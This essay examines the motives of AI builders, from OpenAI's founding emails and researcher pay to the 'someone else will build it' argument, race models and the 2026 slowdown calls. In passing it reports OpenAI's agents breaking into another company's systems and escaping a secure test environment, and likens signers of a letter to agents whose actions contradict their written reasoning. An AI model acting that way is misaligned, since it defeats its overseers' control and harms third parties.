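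People often misdate Hinton's best-known statement about other people's motives. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reprints remarks that Fortune first published in August 2025. Hinton said that short-term profits drive the companies' owners, while researchers work on whatever problems make them curious. Researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise what is in a picture, and do not begin by asking what will become of humanity. According to International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off Without It* (2026), he went further in November 2026, saying that leading executives understand the dangers but put profits first.

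Hinton knows researchers' motives first-hand, since recognising pictures was his own goal. He has less direct knowledge of owners, and "short-term" is an odd description of what they are doing. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports his argument that the largest companies can't earn back what they are spending unless AI replaces human labour, which is a long and risky bet. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025), Hinton says that many people in big companies play down the risk in public, but he makes an exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who he says understands it and wants to do something about it.

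Hinton hasn't come to oppose the technology either. In an October 2026 interview described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI won't stop, because it is too valuable to science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it are too strong. He is evidently still curious. He said he had given one of OpenAI's GPT models a thirty-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and the model designed and ran the experiment in minutes, which would once have taken him about a week.

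### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, a co-founder and its main early donor, left in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned this purpose. Because of the lawsuit, outsiders can read emails and notes that the founders wrote for each other or for themselves.

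Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk in an email in May 2015. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit, and that the staff should get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. In the email he gave fear of a rival, public benefit and money as reasons, but did not mention curiosity.

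Some critics think company leaders' big claims are advertising. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, found that many researchers took that view of predictions that AGI was near. Altman's email counts against the idea that his worry began as a sales pitch, because in 2015 he had nothing to sell. But he wanted the support of Musk, who had publicly called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before, so he may have worded the email to persuade Musk.

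In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Stern's biologists accepted lower pay in return for scientific freedom, and OpenAI's founders understood that AI researchers would value that freedom too. They may have believed in openness, but they also knew it would save them money on salaries.

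In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit company and arguing over who would run it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not tell what drove Altman after working with him for almost two years, so an outsider is much less likely to be able to tell from his speeches.

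Brockman kept a private journal at the time, parts of which became public in early 2026. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Elsewhere he worried whether it would be wrong to turn the organisation into a company without Musk. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the journal out of context. Still, people don't write things like the $1B question to impress anyone, so it is fairly good evidence that money was one of Brockman's motives, though not that it was the main one.

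Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He was already rich, so giving up shares was a smaller sacrifice for him than for most people, but someone who mainly wanted money would have taken them. His motive could still be love of the work, status, power or some mix of these, and the 2017 email suggests that his colleagues had wondered whether he wanted power.

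Keep the Future Human, a campaign website, points out that OpenAI's original mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, while its recent documents refer to building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could fulfil the older mission by helping someone else succeed, but the newer one requires it to build AGI itself.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would have tested OpenAI's motives, because it would be painful for anyone who wanted to be first, while someone who cared only about the outcome could do it gladly. OpenAI has not announced that any rival qualifies. It can always say that none is careful enough or close enough, so the promise has never required it to give anything up.

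### What researchers turn down

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to build a new AI laboratory by hiring its rivals' researchers. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to the New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher with his own start-up, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta roughly doubled the offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had refused a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

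A researcher who turns down $125 million is probably weighing something besides money, since that is already more than most people could spend. Very high pay offers may also confer prestige, because others in the field see them as a measure of how good a researcher is. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the researchers he was recruiting wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most computer chips. It suited him to say that they weren't coming for the money, but the request is very specific, and it is what people would ask for if they wanted to solve the problem themselves and solve it soon.

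Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with a stated focus on safety. He said in 2025 that many of his employees had refused job offers from Meta, some without talking to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic would not match the offers. He attributed the refusals to belief in the mission. He may be right, but investors roughly tripled their valuation of Anthropic between March and September that year, so staying was also very lucrative for employees with shares. Refusing such offers would be stronger evidence of loyalty at a safety-focused company whose shares were falling.

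Meta has offered nine-figure pay to individual researchers, which suggests that it either believes a few months' lead is worth that much or can't bear to be behind. A company that wanted only to make useful products could wait and copy its rivals' methods, as technologists often do.

### Leaving and staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to take part in a rush towards AI that can improve itself. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe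 AI could kill all humans!"

Coxon and Hubinger had the same employer and much the same fear, so neither ignorance nor a difference in pay explains why only Coxon left. But Coxon was making models more capable, while Hubinger was trying to make them safe, and someone in Hubinger's position can believe that leaving would make things worse. Most of the people who train the models don't have that reason to stay.

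Others have left too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He made no specific accusation. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His is the strongest case because he refused when he expected to lose the shares, which is about as clear a sign of conscience as one person's conduct can give.

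Resignations are still rare, as they were at Los Alamos, but AI researchers can leave without permission, explain themselves to millions of people and find another job within days. Secrecy and the army kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing his reasons, whereas Coxon's post received more than 100 million views in a day. If many employees wanted to stop, money would be the main outside obstacle.

Many of them say they want everyone to stop together. In July 2026, more than a thousand people signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond human control. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, and its chief research officer. Thompson observes that most of the signers then went back to work, and he compares them to AI agents whose actions don't match their written reasoning.

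That comparison is a little unfair, because someone can consistently want a rule that slows everybody down and refuse to slow down alone, just as someone can favour higher taxes without sending the government a donation. Signing such a letter fits fear of rivals quite well but fits curiosity badly, because a slowdown would also delay the answers. Its implications for prestige are less clear, since a leading company would keep its place if everyone slowed down at once. Researchers who spoke to Huo for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) thought the companies were too intent on racing and that safety was falling behind.

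Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks employees of the frontier companies why they stay. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a survey in which most respondents put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of a race to AGI, but the questions were about priorities for AI, not people's reasons for working on it. Even a survey about those reasons would be skewed, because people who find the danger unbearable tend to leave or never apply. Those who remain will on average worry less, or have better reasons for staying, than the field as a whole.

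### The case from benefit

Many people in AI say they are building it because it will do enormous good, and this deserves to be taken at least as seriously as any hidden motive. Hassabis has said so since before there was much money in AI. In 2015 he told a Royal Society audience that DeepMind planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. He also said that disease, poverty and climate change may be too complicated for even the cleverest group of people, and that artificial scientists could help.

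DeepMind's conduct partly fits what Hassabis says. Its AlphaFold predicted the shapes of almost all known proteins, and in 2022 the company released the predictions for free, which researchers around the world now use. The work also won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, so we can't tell from this case whether the motive was public benefit or prestige, but a company interested only in profit would have charged for the predictions.

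Amodei has a more personal reason. His father died in 2006 of an illness that killed about half the people who had it, and within roughly four years, new treatment could cure about 95% of patients. Amodei has argued that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. If he is right, every year of delay means that a great many people die of diseases that were about to become curable, and people who call for a pause don't always count those deaths.

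About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about 6 million more deaths. But if the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 82 million of the people now alive. The delay would be worth it for any reduction larger than about 0.07 points. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a reduction of about 0.75 points would be enough.

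Hinton puts the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. For anyone who agrees, the expected benefits are a strong reason to build advanced AI eventually, but a weak reason to build it this year instead of next, unless waiting a year would make it almost no safer. Some researchers believe it wouldn't, arguing that you can't learn to control a system until you have it. A person with a dying parent may also care more about getting the benefits this year than this calculation reflects.

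The benefits might also be available without the most dangerous kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals of its own. They argue that it could suggest hypotheses and design experiments, including in medicine, while people decided what to do. Aguirre makes a similar case for powerful tools that lack independence, breadth or superhuman ability. If the companies only wanted cures, we might expect them to prefer systems like these.

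AI companies have mostly chosen to build agents, which act by themselves over long periods. Aguirre attributes this to money, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and whoever can replace workers can take a share of it. That is plausible, but the choice doesn't prove it, because companies had other reasons to prefer agents. Agents already worked in 2025, when the alternative, Scientist AI, was still a research plan. Agents are also useful to science. Hinton's thirty-year-old idea, for example, was tested because a machine could write and run the code without him.

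### Careful people at the front

Anthropic gives another reason for building what it fears. Its leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the front than to leave the field to those who don't. Safety-minded developers can study the most advanced models, show rivals that precautions are practical, and speak to governments with the authority of people who know how the technology works. The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway needs separate treatment, but if it is true, the rest of the argument is reasonable. Hubinger's work is an example of the benefits Anthropic's leaders describe.

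This argument is also unusually comfortable for researchers, because it lets them see fascinating, highly paid work at the head of their field as a duty. That doesn't make it wrong, but it means sincere belief and self-interest would lead to nearly the same conduct for years.

Staying at the front is also expensive. In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton describes Anthropic as "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to keep up with its competitors, which makes it hard to keep to its original aim. He adds that companies have a legal duty to maximise profits, but that is too strong for Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against shareholders' returns, though the company still faces pressure from investors and rivals.

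A company that wants to lead only so that it can be careful, unlike one driven by plain ambition, should give up its lead when it can no longer keep it and be careful. Coxon thinks Anthropic has already reached that point. Hubinger shares his fear but has not concluded that he should leave.

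## Is "someone else will build it" a good reason to build dangerous AI?

Anthropic's leaders fear powerful AI but defend building it by saying that it is coming anyway. Weapons scientists have long defended their work the same way. If they are right, it hardly matters whether curiosity, vanity or greed drives a particular project, because the world would get the same technology without that project.

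### A permission without a motive

The replaceability argument holds that refusing to build something changes nothing because someone else will build it. In full, it runs like this:

1. If we don't build it, someone else will.
2. Their version will arrive about as soon as ours would have, and will be about as dangerous.
3. So nobody would be safer if we refused.
4. Building something is wrong only if refusing would have made somebody safer.
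5. So it is not wrong for us to build it.

The argument that someone else will build it shows only that building dangerous AI is permissible, which isn't a reason to want to build it. Someone who disliked the work could accept the whole argument and still choose not to do it. People who rely on the argument must therefore also have another motive, such as money, curiosity or a wish to be there when the AI is built.

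Many builders add that it is better for them to build dangerous AI than for a worse rival to do it. That is a real reason to build, but it assumes that it matters who builds it, for example because a careful company will protect us. This contradicts the second step, that a company's choices change nothing.

### Frisch and Peierls, Chadwick, and Musk

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned in a 1940 memorandum that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country" (quoted in Tallarita, *Why would anyone build it?*, 2026). But they thought that Germany might be developing one and that no shelter could protect people from it on a large scale, so the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

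This differs from the replaceability argument, because Frisch and Peierls thought a British bomb would change a great deal by deterring Germany. Their reasoning lost its force when Germany turned out to have no bomb. It also applies only partly to AI. A government might hesitate to use powerful AI against a country that has its own, but the threat of retaliation wouldn't stop a system that has escaped its developers' control, and a second builder makes such an escape more likely.

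James Chadwick, who later led the British team at Los Alamos, came closer to the argument that someone else will build it. In a 1969 interview, he recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable". He believed that everybody would think of it before long and that some country would act. He began taking sleeping pills and said he had not missed a night in the 28 years since.

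Chadwick's sleeplessness suggests that believing the bomb was inevitable did not ease his conscience much. His forecast was also less certain than he thought. Germany soon decided that a bomb was too big a job for wartime. The Soviet Union did build one, but its first bomb closely followed the American design, which Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. The Allies' decision to go ahead therefore helped make Chadwick's prediction come true.

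Elon Musk made a version of this argument in June 2025. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the *Terminator* films real. Then he realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

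Musk drops his objection because he believes AI is coming, and his remaining reason for building it is that he would rather take part. That sounds more like curiosity or a wish for importance than fear of a rival. He may have been thinking aloud, though, and he had given more public-spirited reasons at other times. He had also already joined the race faster than the remark suggests. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

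### When a refusal makes a difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he accepted the excuse in cases where refusing would change nothing at all. But he thought people use it too readily because they overlook small effects and side effects.

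Glover used a story about bandits to illustrate harms too small to notice. A hundred armed men raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each of these small harms still counts as a fraction of the whole. The same reasoning applies to a company with thousands of employees, even though each can truthfully say that it would carry on without them.

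"Someone else will build it" is still a better argument for individual employees than for companies, since a frontier company can usually hire a replacement. But Meta's nine-figure offers suggest that companies don't regard the best researchers as interchangeable, so the argument is weak for a researcher who accepts one.

If a company refuses to build dangerous AI, the most obvious thing it could change is when the AI gets built. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his later essay he says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one dropped out, the delay would probably be months at most. By the rough calculation used earlier for a one-year delay, even a six-week delay would be worth it if it cut the risk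 of extinction by 0.01 percentage points.

A refusal can also influence other people. Anthropic could presumably replace Jacob Coxon, but four days after he announced his resignation, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) links the two events. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the calls, and Amodei gave other reasons, chiefly that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Still, Coxon's departure had effects beyond the loss of one employee.

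Amodei thinks a company can lead by example more effectively from inside the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to copy its speed as well as its precautions, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that setting an example from second place would work to some extent. His argument therefore supports having a careful company near the front, but doesn't show that the company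 has to lead.

Some philosophers object to this argument even when a refusal would change nothing. Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work but hates chemical weapons. George hears that if he refuses a job making them, a keener man will take it. Williams thought George's convictions should count for something, whatever the other man does. Glover suspected that such a refusal could be self-indulgent, because it protects the refuser's virtue without protecting anyone else.

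Derek Parfit gave a less personal objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shot made a difference, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter did wrong. Parfit said we should also ask what people do together. If he is right, the fourth step of the argument fails, and several companies that each point to the others share responsibility for the result. But a company that accepts this learns only that it is doing wrong, not how to make anyone safer if its rivals will not stop.

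### What another team does to a race

Refusing also leaves one fewer competitor. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out why that matters in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and can trade safety for speed, much as scientists racing for priority skip checks. The model has four steps:

1. Each team has a level of skill, which chance decides. In the simplest version it lies anywhere between 0 and 1.
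2. Each team chooses a level of safety, also between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI either works safely or causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A completely hostile team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

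If two hostile teams know nothing about either team's skill and both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected result of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected result to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so the team gains by cutting. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. At that point, a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it already expects. Both teams stop there, but the winner's AI now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected result has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and neither is more likely to win than before.

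With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose by taking risks. The danger also rises if the teams know one another's skill. A follower that would otherwise lose has nothing to gain from caution, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The table gives the risk of disaster when the teams are completely hostile.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
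|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams greatly reduces the risk. If each team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, two teams without information would take every precaution, and the risk with five such teams would fall from 80% to 60%. The risk also falls if skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

We can use the same rules to test the claim that careful people should join the race. Careful people reduce the risk a lot if they replace a careless team, but hardly at all if they add another team to the race. If one of two hostile teams commits to full safety and the other believes it, the second team can win two races in three while cutting its own safety only to about 0.82, so the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. If a careful team instead joins a race between two ordinary teams, it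 wins only about 4% of the time, and the risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each added a competitor to the AI race without replacing an existing one. Their founders could truthfully say that others were already building advanced AI, but each new company made that excuse a little stronger for the next.

The model assumes one winner and no second chances, while real companies can learn from one another's accidents and safety research. Its percentages depend on invented starting values, so they don't predict the actual risk from AI. The model is more reliable in showing that, when hostile teams can go faster by cutting back on safety, an extra team that behaves like the rest adds to the danger and doesn't just take a place another team would have filled.

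### Would they stop if the others did?

A developer who says "we build only because they are building" is claiming that it would stop if the others did. The tables below rank the four possible outcomes by the developer's preferences, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first table describes a developer who would most like everyone to stop.

| | Others stop | Others build |
|---|---|---|
| **We stop** | 4 | 1 |
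| **We build** | 3 | 2 |

This developer does best by doing what the others do. It needs assurance that they will hold back, but nobody has to force it to do the same. The developer in the second table would most like to be the only one building.

| | Others stop | Others build |
|---|---|---|
| **We stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **We build** | 4 | 2 |

Building is now the better choice in both columns, so the developer would carry on even if its rivals stopped. Rivalry is therefore not its reason. The reason could be profit, curiosity, glory or a sincere belief in the benefits, but the table doesn't show which. The scientists at Los Alamos faced roughly this test when Germany surrendered, although the United States was still at war with Japan.

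The two developers behave identically as long as everyone is building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone might be safer slowing down together but nobody dares to go first. That description fits both tables, but only the second is strictly a prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters for policy because inspection might be enough to stop the first developer, while the second would cheat unless it expected a penalty.

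Even the first developer may need a lot of assurance that its rivals will stop. If we treat the rankings as scores, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance that they all will is above one half. With three rivals, each independently 80% likely to stop, that chance is 51%, just enough. With a fourth it falls to 41%, so even a developer that sincerely wants everyone to stop will keep building.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

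The July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, reads as if people with the first set of preferences wrote it. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a common pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Developers in the first table lack that common knowledge, because each may want to stop without knowing that the others do.

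But a developer from the second table could sign just as sincerely, since it too would rather everyone stopped than everyone built. The letter also called for the means to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

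On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first at once. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

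They gave up very little by agreeing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know the call for a slowdown was a bid to shape regulation in their favour, or an election trick. The challenge was fair, and the companies have only partly met it since.

Companies kept releasing new models. By mid-November, Google had released Gemini 4, and the research group Epoch AI was comparing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or progress, and companies often release models months after they begin training them. But his definition of pacing is so loose that almost any release would fit it.

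A report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more awkward for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding the company back. It studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October, so most of the acceleration came before Amodei's call, and the report can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Anthropic had also invited METR in and given it internal data. A company that only wanted to look careful would have avoided that, although Anthropic redacted some details.

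Both companies have also slowed down alone, although the July letter made this sound nearly impossible. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face in July forced OpenAI to pause its training. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after OpenAI's agents again escaped a secure test environment, and OpenAI later said this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for days without collapsing. They are weak evidence of its preferences, since any company might stop work after an accident until it had repaired the damage.

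Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it also plans to wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage without any promise from its rivals. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway. Amodei also announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors and legislators were paying attention.

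### The law and China as obstacles

Developers who want assurance have to talk to one another, and American competition law makes that risky. On 18 September, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. They alleged that the leaders' public agreement was an illegal deal that would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cited the July letter as an early sign of coordination. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

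The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Barring collective restraint leaves a developer in the first table with only the option it fears, slowing down alone, when it needs others to slow down too. A developer in the second table can use the law as an excuse, calling for an agreement that it doesn't expect to be allowed to make.

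The other obstacle companies cite is China, which called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic". Amodei once told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. In his September essay, he wrote more precisely that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, which leaves them some room. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would set America back perhaps 1–2% in the race.

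*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats competition with China as a justification that researchers thought of afterwards, since OpenAI's founders did not mention China when they began. The paper is right about China, but Altman's 2015 email already named Google as a rival. Still, it is suspicious that the argument for building stayed the same when the rival changed, which suggests that the rival may not be the whole reason.

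### Trapped or insincere?

On one reading, the company leaders mean what they say but cannot act on it alone. Anthropic's delay and its invitation to METR fit this reading well. In September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That fits well too, although a company that had fallen behind might have other reasons to wait.

The other reading is that the people calling for a slowdown are serving their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared an August lull in AI development to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, which suits whoever is in front. But self-interest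 explains Amodei's position better than Musk's, since Musk's models were behind and he would have been giving up a chance to catch up.

By the test in the tables, rivalry is not Amodei's main reason for building AI. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and only "infeasible" is a claim about rivals. His reasons to continue include the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, and both would remain if every competitor closed. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safety was possible. Rivalry may still be his reason for building AI this fast, a claim that can be tested against his conduct.

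No AI developer has yet had to decide whether to slow down while knowing for certain that the others had. Amodei wants evaluators inside every company, which could create that situation. Developers who sincerely want to slow down could then do so with less fear of losing, and any company that still refused could no longer blame its rivals.

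## What do people build with AI when nobody needs it?

Frontier AI companies have rivals, investors and customers, so curiosity is never the only possible reason for what they build. Some smaller AI projects have had no customer, no military sponsor and little money at stake. Students, hobbyists and engineers with access to idle machines started most of them, and a few explained their reasons at the time.

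### The student who copied GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and false news. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own copy of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

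Leahy estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that replicating the model took him about 200 hours, mostly alone in a university computer lab, and cost him €600 to €800. He joked that other people spend their money on going out with friends. Google lent him the chips for free, "without requiring any kind of rigorous, formal qualifications". He had never used such chips or built that kind of model before. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

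On 6 June, after he had trained the model, Leahy published his main defence of releasing it, an 11,000-word essay arguing that the release might push people to deal with misinformation sooner. A week later he announced that he would keep the model to himself. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum discussion named after his second essay, follows his change of mind. An hour with OpenAI's staff had not persuaded him. Then Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told him that somebody will someday create something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague is worried. Leahy admitted that this is hard for curious hackers, because "doing cool things fast is what we do."

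Some people in the discussion suspected that status had moved Leahy more than argument. They thought that important people had treated him with respect and his copy did not work well, so an essay on holding back was a more dignified ending than a release. The original poster replied that Leahy had not given in after meeting OpenAI, the most prestigious group he talked to, and that he had also answered plenty of rude strangers.

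The copy was poor. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reports that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of predicting text, compared with 18.67 for the original (lower is better). He thought it was less dangerous than the smallest model OpenAI had already released, so he gave up little by withholding it. His decision to stop working on it is better evidence of restraint, because he believed he had found the faults, thought they would be easy to fix, and was "very tempted to continue tinkering".

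Two master's students at Brown University did release a copy of GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google had again provided, at about $50,000. They gave two public-spirited reasons for the release: other researchers could build on the model, and large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. They also made the replaceability argument that, since two students with no experience of language models had managed it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too.

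OpenAI released the full model itself in November. It said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this would help people detect the model's output and provide a test case for releasing a model in stages.

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that aimed, according to *GPT-Neo*, to copy a model the size of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and give it away. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, he later founded an AI safety company and now works for a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

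### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, used GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's free models, for a prank. He trained it further on three and a half years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous message site notorious for racism. He then had bots post on the board as if they were people, and released a video about it on 3 June 2022, as The Gradient recounts.

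The model and the posts were both free to download, so Kilcher had to pay for little besides further training. The bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic. He improved them and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, quotes his delighted description of the model as "good, in a terrible sense".

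Kilcher could hope for an audience, which brings standing and, on YouTube, income. But he doesn't seem to have had any use in mind for thirty thousand offensive posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher in Adelaide, imagined an application to an ethics committee that gave the plan as "to see what happens". When Kilcher summed up the results, he mentioned that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board and called that "a good legacy for now".

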